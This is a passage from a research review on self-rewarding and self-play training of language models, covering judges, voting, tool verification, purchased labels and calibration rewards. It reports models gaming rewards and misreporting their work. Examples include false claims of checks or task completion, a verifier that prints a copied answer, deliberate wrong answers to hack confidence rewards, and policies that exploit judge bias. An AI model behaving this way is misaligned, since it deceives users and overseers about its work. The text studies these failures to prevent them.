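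In SPIN, the model never judges which answer is correct. If the human answer to 17 × 24 is 408 and the model writes 398, training favors 408, however sure the model is of its own answer. SPIN can still be unstable for a different reason. *SPACE* (Wang, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that compare real and self-generated answers consider only the gap between their probabilities. Suppose the human answer's probability falls from 10% to 5% while that of the model's own answer falls from 20% to 2%. The gap has moved in the right direction, but the model has become less likely to give the human answer.

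Imitation can also teach a model to overclaim. A person may truthfully write "I tested this on my laptop" under a piece of code. A model that learns to reproduce such answers may write the same sentence without having run anything, even though its training involved no self-judgment.

### G-Zero: an answer with a hint beats one without

R-Zero's vote requires short answers that a program can compare, so it can't score a story or career advice. A model could judge such answers, but the solver might then learn to exploit the judge's bias toward length or formatting. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for open-ended tasks that has no judge.

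The Proposer writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the Generator, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it learns to write similar answers without help.

The Proposer's reward, called Hint-δ, measures how much less likely the hint makes the Generator's unaided answer. For an answer with T tokens, a₁ to a_T, it is

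δ = (1/T) × the sum over t of [ln P(a_t | request) − ln P(a_t | request, hint)],

where each probability also takes into account the answer's earlier tokens. If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reasoning is that δ can be large only when the request is hard for the Generator and the hint supplies something it lacked.

Several precautions make this reward harder to exploit. It is averaged over tokens so that longer answers don't automatically score higher, and penalties discourage long hints and near-duplicate requests. The training set leaves out the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer, as well as pairs in which the hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the other.

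Without a judge, looking convincing doesn't help a wrong answer get rewarded. But δ measures any change, including a change for the worse. Suppose the Generator correctly answers 408 and the hint wrongly states that 17 × 4 is 58. The hint makes 408 less likely, so the Proposer earns reward for it. If the pair passes the filters, DPO trains the Generator to prefer 398 to 408.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of G-Zero, but it depends on the hinted answer rarely being the worse one. The bound on the Generator's shortfall grows with the number and size of these mistakes. The guarantee is also only that at least one round produces a good model, and finding that round would require an outside test.

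G-Zero's measured gains are modest. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for a Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model, both with 8 billion parameters. Four of the seven scores come from the same instruction-following test. G-Zero trains without a judge model, but its largest conversational gain, a rise in Llama's win rate from 24.1% to 27.9%, comes from comparisons that another language model judged.

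Hints could also affect what a model says about its work. If a hint recommends checking the figures, the hinted answer may include "I have checked the figures", and DPO will favour that answer whether or not the model checked them. The filters would not catch this. I know of no evidence that it happened in G-Zero, but counting such sentences before and after training would be easy.

### When the problems become too familiar

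A self-play loop can also fail when every verdict is correct. In *OCNR*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) study runs in which performance improves at first and then declines over later rounds. They attribute the decline to the proposer, which increasingly writes problems from a narrow, familiar range. The solver learns less and less from these problems, and training becomes unstable.

Their remedy is a detector trained on the problems that the solver has already seen. It uses the solver's internal representations, so it can recognise an old problem that has been reworded. The proposer loses reward when it writes a problem too similar to earlier ones. In tests on mathematics and coding, this prevented the regression and let models keep improving over many more rounds.

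*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar diagnosis for systems like R-Zero. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can avoid the penalty by returning to an old type of question in a later round or by rewording the same problem.

This failure needs a different remedy from misjudged success, because stale problems would not become useful even if their labels were correct. A novelty reward does not correct wrong labels, and in a loop that labels answers by vote, it might produce more of them if votes are less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Both failures could occur in the same run, since R-Zero's labels got worse over the same rounds in which its questions may have become repetitive. Researchers could separate them by adding the novelty reward to R-Zero and measuring scores and label accuracy again. If scores stopped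 falling while the labels remained as poor as before, the familiarity of the questions would be the better explanation for the original decline.

### Collapse under an outside grader

A model's performance can also rise and then collapse when the model neither sets the problems nor judges the solutions. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming. A fixed program ran the solutions and rewarded only those that worked. In one run of the larger model, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Penalties for drifting from a reference model did not prevent such falls.

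Lin also ran chains of ten short training runs, each lasting 20 steps and continuing from the last. Across 47 of these runs with the larger model, the pass rate peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. The gap between the peak and final pass rates was about the same with a version of DeepSeek's group-based algorithm. Lin attributes the drop to continued training narrowing the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, but the experiments did not track how varied the solutions were.

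The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker than these figures suggest, because the readings vary so much. When Lin restarted training from step 150 of the long run, a point described as collapsed, the first reading was 41%. A restart from the peak began at 63% and ended at 81%, but averaged only 27%. With readings this noisy, the highest of 20 will usually be well above the last even if the model isn't getting worse. The results on held-out problems also conflict. After five short runs, the larger model scored 12% on one set and 42% on another, although an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about the same on both. But Lin cites other recent work that reports similar collapses with checkable rewards, so the pattern probably doesn't come from this setup alone.

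A rise followed by a fall therefore doesn't show that self-judgment caused the fall. The natural control is a second run that differs only in basing the reward on correct answers. On fixed problems, the run that Shafayat and colleagues trained with true labels kept improving, which suggests that the votes caused the fall. The main R-Zero experiments don't include a matching run in which the Solver trains on the Challenger's questions with corrected labels, so they can't establish the cause.

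The reward curve also helps to tell the cases apart. In Lin's runs the reward was the pass rate, so it visibly fell when the model got worse. But in the collapses under majority voting, the reward stayed high and was a misleading measure of success.

### Did anyone measure the models' claims?

The main results for Absolute Zero, R-Zero and G-Zero, and those in Lin's paper, cover test scores, rewards and, for R-Zero, label accuracy. None of them measures what the trained models say about their own success. R-Zero's label accuracy comes closest. Gemini judged more than half of the pseudo-labels wrong by the fourth round. But pseudo-labels are internal training records, and the model never presents them to a user as statements about its work.

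Absolute Zero's transcripts contain statements that researchers could check. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model looks for an input that makes a program return 1. It rejects several candidates that fail and concludes of the last one, "This matches our output." Python then runs the program on that input. If the statement is false, the answer fails, and training makes both the answer and the statement less likely. A correct guess with an invented calculation would still earn full reward, so the check covers only the conclusion, not the model's account of how it reached it. R-Zero lacks this check because only the vote decides the reward.

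Researchers could use R-Zero's question sets to test directly for overclaiming, since GPT-4o has already supplied reference answers for three rounds. They could have the Solver from each round answer those questions, state its confidence and report any checks it made. They could then see whether confidence rose as the labels became less accurate, and whether the reported checks appear in the Solver's working.

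## Experiments that add an independent check

A self-rewarding loop goes wrong when the model judges an answer using the same belief that produced it. Several groups have tried to prevent this by adding other information. The easiest source is a second attempt by the same model. Other sources are extra copies of the model, the results of running code, and people who know the right answers.

### Making the judge answer first

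Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers after self-play. To make it check more carefully, Zhou told it to solve each problem itself before scoring the candidate answer, and to reject the candidate when in doubt. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing anything, and a candidate answer passed only if it matched the judge's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout. Hiding the candidate answer gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

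Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that a visible answer pulls the judge towards it unless the judge has already committed to another. But the two procedures also differ in how much work the judge can do. When told to recompute, the judge still had to reply briefly and give its score first, so it apparently had no room to work anything out before its verdict. When it answered without seeing the candidate answer, it solved 93% of the problems, whereas the same model solved about 20% as a policy that could not reason. The experiment is good evidence that a judge catches these errors if it works through the problem itself, and weaker evidence that seeing the candidate answer had misled it.

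Zhou also proves a limit on how often such a judge can accept wrong answers. If the candidate has no influence on the judge's own answer and the judge accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The false-positive rate is therefore at most the judge's error rate, which is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems. The measured rate was lower, as one would expect if two wrong attempts at a problem often give different answers. Strictly, the limit depends on the judge's accuracy on problems that the policy got wrong, which will usually be the harder ones.

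This limit offers little protection when the judge and the policy share their errors. Suppose that both are the same model with the same room to reason, and that it answers 398 to 17 × 24 three times out of four and 408 otherwise. A blind second attempt will confirm a 398 75% of the time and a correct 408 only 25% of the time. The limit is also 75%, so the judge stays within it while still favouring the wrong answer. The check is in effect a vote between two rollouts. It is independent of the candidate, but it is not an external anchor because the result still depends on the model's own beliefs. Zhou's runs avoided this problem because the judge could reason and the policy could not, which made the judge the stronger solver.

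Under those favourable conditions, the check also worked as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, blind solving accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from before and after training. When the reward was the ordinary judge's verdict, acceptance on the same questions had risen from 65% to 89%. Zhou then trained Gemma-3-12B three times with the Qwen model as the blind solver, and the false-positive rate stayed below 1%. The new reward stopped the models from learning to write convincing errors, but it did not improve their accuracy in either set of runs.

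Answering first can also widen the gap between a judge's approval rate and the true pass rate. In the programming task where a judge picks one of 16 candidate programs, Zhou had each judge sketch its own solution before scoring. This narrowed the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 points to 64 for the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion.

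Zhou attributes the smallest judge's greater leniency to its own solutions, which were mostly wrong. Wrong solutions alone would not make it more lenient if it required an exact match, but two programs rarely match word for word, so the judge must decide whether a candidate agrees with its own approach. The same small model also wrote the candidates, so a candidate that shared the judge's misunderstanding would probably look right to it.

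The method takes more compute than ordinary judging because the judge has to solve every problem. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver could use up to 2,048 tokens per problem, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Having the judge answer first works only when a problem has one right answer, and puzzles in the arithmetic game Countdown usually have several. To make 12 from 2, 4 and 6, a solver can write 2 + 4 + 6 or 6 × 4 ÷ 2. A judge that had committed to the first expression would wrongly reject the second. The sensible check is to calculate the value of the candidate expression.

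He and colleagues used such a check to train two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. After each model wrote an expression, the researchers prompted it again to return true or false.

The paper is ambiguous about what set the reward, but it was probably the model's own verdict, with an exact scoring program used only to measure the verdict's accuracy. One sentence suggests that the program set the reward in every run. However, He and colleagues list training on the program's reward as a separate condition and call the verdict the "proxy reward used during training". They also report how often the rewards agreed with the program, which would have been 100% of the time if the program had set them.

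On that reading, the result is encouraging. Both models ended with higher accuracy on new puzzles than when they were rewarded for low entropy. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit its judge. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. But the verdicts' accuracy settled somewhere above 50%, so many may still have been wrong.

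The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two judging prompts. The successful prompt contained instructions to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression, to calculate the value, and not to look for a new solution. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from just over 60% to more than 80%. As in the experiments by Simonds and colleagues, an exact program was needed to distinguish a good prompt from a bad one.

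### Combining the votes of several copies

A vote among one model's rollouts repeats that model's mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues try to correct this statistically with a method called RLER (*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, 2025; presented at ICML 2026). They first separate three sources of bias in self-rewards.

Two questions with eight rollouts each are enough to show all three. On the first question, every rollout is correct. On the second, six rollouts answer 398 and two answer 408, and the majority vote sets the rewards.

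- Noise is the average difference between the reward given and the true reward. All eight rewards on the second question are wrong, so the noise over both questions is 0.5.
- Coupling is how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion. It is at its maximum here, because the reward is simply the model's vote.
- Skew is a tilt towards rewarding wrong answers. Of the 16 rollouts, ten are correct and six are wrong, so random errors would deny reward to five correct rollouts for every three wrong ones they rewarded. The vote denies reward to two correct rollouts and rewards six wrong ones.

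(Tan and colleagues define skew for a single question, but the tilt in this example appears only when the two questions are taken together.)

Tan and colleagues tested how much harm each bias does by corrupting true rewards on arithmetic problems in controlled ways. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

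RLER's main remedy for coupling is to train two copies of the model side by side. The copies update on different questions, which keeps them from becoming too similar. Each copy writes eight rollouts per question, and all 16 count towards a shared vote. If one copy answers 398 in six of its rollouts, the other does so in only one, and the remaining rollouts all answer 408, then 408 wins the vote by nine to seven. The first copy is then rewarded for answering 408, even though most of its own rollouts answered 398.

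To reduce noise, RLER blends two rewards. One is all or nothing, depending on whether an answer matches the winning answer, and the other is the answer's share of the vote. The all-or-nothing reward gets less weight when the vote is divided. If its weight equals the winner's share of 9/16, then 408 earns about 0.81 and 398 about 0.19. At least in the standard version of DeepSeek's algorithm, blending has no effect when only two answers appear, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards, which restores the full contrast. With three or more answers, blending lets a plausible runner-up keep some credit.

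RLER addresses skew by choosing which rollouts enter the update. When the vote is divided, it uses fewer rollouts with the winning answer. On questions where the winning answer was wrong, this reduced the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%. After training, Tan and colleagues merged the two copies into one model.

They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, where majority voting had collapsed in earlier experiments. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

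| Source of the reward | Single-attempt accuracy | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language-model judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

On single attempts, the model trained with RLER came within 1.4 points of the model trained on true labels. Much of its gain seems to have come from more reliably solving problems it could already solve, since it solved slightly fewer problems in eight attempts than it had before training (right-hand column). Training on the judge's verdicts left the model much worse than it was before training.

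RLER needs no more rollouts than ordinary voting, but it requires training two copies of the model. It also can't correct an error that both copies make. The copies start with the same tendencies, and if both usually give the wrong answer 398, their shared vote rewards it.

Correcting known biases may also let others grow. *Reward Bias Substitution*, another ICML 2026 paper, examines fixes that target a single flaw in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. After such a fix, the policy can learn to exploit a related flaw instead. The paper proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish this outcome from a successful fix, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. A developer would need to examine what the policy writes after training.

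### Running code to weight the vote

Running code adds information that does not depend on any model's opinion. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) keep the majority vote but add a second language model, the verifier, which reads the question and a rollout and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one.

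In the running example, six rollouts answer 398 and two give the correct answer, 408. If the programs confirm both correct rollouts and none of the others, 408 wins by ten votes to six. If they confirm only one of the correct rollouts, the vote ties at six each. The method can therefore select a correct minority answer, but only if enough rollouts reach that answer and the verifier confirms them.

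The researchers trained five small models directly on test questions, without using the answers. The tool-weighted vote beat the plain vote for every model on all three test sets. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%, a difference of about one and a half of the 30 problems. Gains on the two easier sets were between one and three percentage points.

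Executing the code accounted for about half of that largest gain. With the same verifier but no Python, the score was 18.3%. Using the policy as its own verifier kept most of the gain for two larger models, but only 0.9 of the five points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The result was clearer on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which from what they say. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for an exact solver to check, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The exact solver can settle these puzzles completely once the translation is right.

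Translation is the weak point. The verifiers judged only 73% to 75% of rollouts correctly, and even that figure may overstate their skill, because a verifier that rejected everything would be 84% accurate on a policy that is right 16% of the time. Liao and colleagues found that giving confirmed rollouts extra votes was more reliable than discarding the rest, because a strict filter throws out many correct answers. Training with a verifier of only 0.5 billion parameters gave an average accuracy of 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting.

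Checking 64 rollouts per question used 61% more tokens than voting alone, but 16 checked rollouts gave better results than 64 unchecked ones with 60% fewer tokens. Running each program took about a twentieth of a second.

Performance fell when the policy itself called Python during its rollouts and the majority vote was taken over the results. Liao and colleagues suggest that errors in the policy's code mixed with errors in its reasoning, and that the vote amplified both.

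### Paying for some of the true labels

A direct way to correct a wrong vote is to ask someone who knows the answer. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study how to do this on a limited budget. When they repeated majority-vote training on DAPO with three Qwen3 models, accuracy rose and then collapsed. In a second set of runs, they used the true answers only to remove questions with a wrong majority, and training became stable. This is strong evidence that wrong votes, rather than prolonged reinforcement learning in general, caused the collapse.

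The harder problem is deciding which questions deserve a label. Wang and colleagues compare the update that the vote would produce with the one that the true answer would produce. For each rollout, they take the distance of its reward from the group average, divided by the spread of the rewards. For the six rollouts that answer 398 and the two that answer 408, the values are:

| Answer | Rollouts | With the vote | With the true answer |
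|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 408 | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The score for the question is the square root of the summed squared differences, about 5.7 here. That is the maximum for eight rollouts, because the two updates point in exactly opposite directions. If the votes were split but no rollout was correct, the score would be 2.8, because the true answer would cancel a bad update without supplying a good one. If all eight rollouts gave the same wrong answer, the score would be zero, because neither label would change the model. Getting the true label would then be a waste.

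Calculating this score requires knowing the correct answer, so the full method, CARE, predicts the score instead. It trains two small neural networks on the labels obtained so far. Their inputs include the policy's internal representations, the lengths of the rollouts and how the votes split. One network estimates whether the majority answer is right. For questions where the majority is probably wrong, the other estimates how many of the remaining rollouts are correct, which determines the score.

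In the main experiments, CARE bought labels for 20% of the questions in each batch. It kept the majority answer for another 10% to 25%, where the vote looked most reliable, and dropped the rest. DAPO has 17,398 problems, so this came to about 3,500 labels per pass, or 7,000 over the two passes if repeated questions count twice. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Size of the Qwen3 model | Votes only | 20% labelled at random, votes for the rest | CARE | All labelled |
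|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

With 20% of the labels, CARE prevented collapse, but random labelling on the same budget did not. The researchers' stated goal suggests that the scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint. If so, the table understates the difference.

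Much of CARE's advantage may come from the votes it leaves out of training. Random labelling did better when Wang and colleagues left out the votes and trained only on the labelled questions. CARE also beat a method that used the true scores to choose its labels but kept every remaining vote, right or wrong. A smaller set of labels might therefore be enough if training discarded more of the doubtful votes, so the results don't show that 20% is a threshold for stability.

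CARE needs only about 8% more training time than random labelling with the doubtful votes removed. Its main drawback is that it needs labels, so someone must be able to supply correct answers during training. Early stopping needed only about 174 labels in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, but it also ended the model's learning. The CARE experiments covered only mathematics and logic, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

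### Training a verifier on expert marks

A mathematical proof has no short final answer to compare with a majority vote or a blind solver's answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek therefore began by training a verifier, a model that marks proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and had mathematicians mark a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its mark, and it earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' mark.

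Under this reward, a verifier could still give a bad proof the right mark while describing faults that didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those ratings to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and whether they justify the mark. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate mark with invented faults earned little.

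The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed just as accurate. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the training reward. Zhou's experiments show why a rise in such ratings needs an outside check.

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's mark as the reward. When they asked this generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. The proof's mark makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how close the generator's self-grade is to the verifier's mark, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its self-criticism. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are:

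| Verifier's mark | Generator's self-grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Africa and Ting's self-graded models could earn full reward by scoring any output 1.0. Here, a model that gives itself 1.0 for a proof the verifier has failed earns nothing. Admitting the failure earns 0.24, which is still far less than a correct proof earns.

The incentive depends on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose a proof contains a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so the verifier gives it a mark of 1. A generator that notices the flaw and gives itself 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that claims full marks earns 1.00. Training then rewards overclaiming on the errors that the verifier fails to detect.

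Human marking also became less important as training went on, and in the last two rounds an automated process replaced it entirely. To label each new proof, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier on it many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. The proof received the lowest mark if enough analyses supported that mark, and counted as correct if no valid fault turned up. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof whose flaw every analysis missed would have entered the next verifier's training data labeled as correct. The generator also started each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two could easily miss the same flaws.

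As an outside check on the final results, mathematicians marked the model's best proofs. They found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its work. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to report its failures accurately on difficult tasks, but it comes from a handful of problems and took a large amount of computation. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and could continue for 16 rounds.

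### How models can game tests and tools

An external tool checks only what it is given. Liao and colleagues' smallest verifier often wrote programs that calculated nothing. In one case, it wrote several lines of comments with invented reasoning about a grid puzzle, then printed the number 1, which it had copied from the rollout. Python ran the program correctly and the output matched the rollout's answer, so the check passed, even though the instructions had expressly forbidden such programs.

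The verifier in that experiment earned no reward for approving rollouts, so the likely cause was lack of ability. If a policy writes its own checks and earns reward when they pass, training could teach it the same trick. The interpreter would still run each check exactly as written, but a pass would add no information beyond the policy's own claim.

Test suites have a similar weakness. If the only test of a multiplication program is 17 × 24, a program that always returns 408 will pass. More tests make it harder for a wrong program to pass, especially if the model can't see or edit them, but they still cover only a sample of what the program should do. A proof checker is stricter because it checks every step. But someone must still translate the original problem into formal language, and the checker can't check whether that translation is faithful.

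These tools also don't check most of the text around the result. If a coding agent fixes a bug, passes every hidden test and falsely adds, "I also confirmed that the change works on older phones," a reward based only on the tests reinforces the overclaim along with the fix. None of the experiments with votes, tools or purchased labels measured claims like this.

### Tasks without an anchor

For many tasks, no tool or answer key can show whether the work is good. Zhou suggests that a judge could still commit to something, such as a list of criteria, before reading an answer. This would stop the judge from adjusting its standards to suit the answer, but the judge would still have to decide whether the answer meets those standards. In the earlier experiment with science questions, the criteria were also fixed in advance, and the model earned marks by falsely stating that it had met them.

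DeepSeek's approach works for more kinds of tasks, because experts can mark work that no program can. But the experts must be able to recognise good work and mostly agree about it. Mathematicians marking contest proofs usually meet both conditions, but people judging an argument about a moral dilemma often don't, and nobody yet knows whether a forecast about the next decade is right. A verifier trained on marks for such work would learn what the markers find convincing.

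A model's report on its work may be checkable even when the task has no answer key. Suppose a model writes a history essay and says it read 12 archive documents. A log can show whether it opened them, even though no program can decide whether the essay's argument is good. A training reward could use that check.

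## Experiments that reward accurate reports of failure

A reward that depends only on results does not favor accurate reports over false ones. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent had to deliver audio clips and accurately report whether it had delivered them. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried to send the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. One attempt ended with an apology and the other with a false claim that the delivery was complete. The checking program evaluated only the final state and gave both attempts full reward.

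*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a model's reports can drift when training rewards only success. The researchers taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit when its solution to a Countdown puzzle had failed. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only solved puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Half the runs finished above the starting model's admission rate of 68% and half below it. When the models didn't admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. They falsely claimed success after 9% to 28% of failures, and the range was 2% to 59% in runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

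Very small differences between runs could greatly raise or lower the admission rate. Splitting the same batches of data differently, which changes only how the computer rounds its sums, produced rates from 19% to 85%. The task reward also slightly reduced honesty. An admission appears only in a failed attempt, so an update that makes the failed attempt less likely also makes the admission less likely. Removing this effect did not make the results consistent across runs, but smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

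One remedy is to penalise drift from the starting model, but only on failed attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. The penalty preserves honesty the model already has. Other researchers have tried to instil honesty by rewarding the report itself.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose that a model states a confidence q in an answer that has a probability p of being right. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is therefore (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. On average it is

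p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, it loses 0.24 on average by saying 60%, 0.33 by saying 90% and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for inaccurate stated confidence. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence, was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the penalty. Accuracy was nearly the same (63.0%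 and 62.1%). Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to think about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Supervised training can also make a model's confidence more reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured a model's confidence on open-ended questions as the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Supervised training on checked answers cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 across seven tasks, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable.

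All of this requires an outcome that the model can't change. Suppose that the model's own verdict v replaces it, with 1 for accepting the answer and 0 for rejecting it. The reward used by Damani and colleagues becomes

v − (q − v)².

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when the model accepts its answer and states complete certainty. The probability of being right, p, no longer appears, so the best policy is the same whether the model is right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Without the added reward for correctness, rejecting every answer with zero confidence would do equally well.

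Using a separate judge prevents this shortcut, but the model is then rewarded most for stating the probability that the judge will accept its answer. A model perfectly calibrated to the judge in Zhou's self-play experiment would state an average confidence of 94% while getting only about 20% of its answers right.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

Scoring a model's stated confidence against true outcomes can also backfire. The model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it loses nothing. Its report is truthful, so it hasn't overclaimed, but its answer is useless. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

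Adding a reward of 1 for correctness removes the incentive to make deliberate errors. With a 0.6 chance of being right, honest effort now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error still earns 0. In general, if the chance of being right is p, honest effort earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative and increases with p.

The balance between the two parts matters. If the penalty counts double, honest effort earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question that the model would get right 30% of the time, honest effort earns −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove a general rule for rewards that make honest confidence optimal: to prevent hacking, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one, even when the stated confidence is close to zero.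 The doubled penalty breaks this rule, because a correct answer given with almost no confidence earns about −1 and a wrong one about 0.

They tested these rewards on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on questions with some of the source text removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
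| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, the doubled penalty hurt results on the hard questions proportionally the most. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The formula fit the results on mathematics less well. On one problem set, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right about a third of the time. On another, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although honest effort should still have earned more reward than hacking on any problem that the model usually solved. The formula predicts when hacking earns more reward, but not whether a model will learn to hack during training or how far the hacking will spread.

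### Credit for stopping safely

A model could also choose not to answer instead of stating its confidence. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model a "fallback", a safe alternative to claiming success. In mathematics, the fallback is to say "I don't know". They suggest that an agent could undo its changes, tell the user that it is stuck or pass the task to another model. An outside check classifies each attempt as a success, fallback or error. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error and c for a fallback, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the model should be.

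With this reward, answering earns p on average and the fallback earns c, so the model should answer only when p is greater than c. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach this. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, the policy soon went there every time at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, and it stopped using the square at c = 0.1. Training stalls when nearly all of a policy's attempts end the same way, as majority-vote training does once all the rollouts agree.

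The researchers' alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × ln(probability of success) + c × ln(1 − probability of error).

The successful attempts at a problem split a credit of 1 − c equally, and all attempts that avoid an error split a credit of c. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets the full 1 − c, whereas if eight succeed, each gets an eighth of it. Rare successes therefore keep a strong influence on training.

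Because of the logarithms, this objective also encourages less caution than the plain reward. Suppose a model is right with a fixed probability p whenever it answers, and p is below c. It then maximizes the objective by answering a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, that is 22% of the time, whereas it would maximize the plain reward by never answering.

Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer at five levels of caution, selected by an instruction in the prompt. On AIME problems, its error rate fell from 79.1% at the boldest level to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Because the model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest level, it solved at most 17.8% at the most cautious level and declined to answer at least 73%. The answers it did give at the most cautious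 level were still wrong at least a third of the time.

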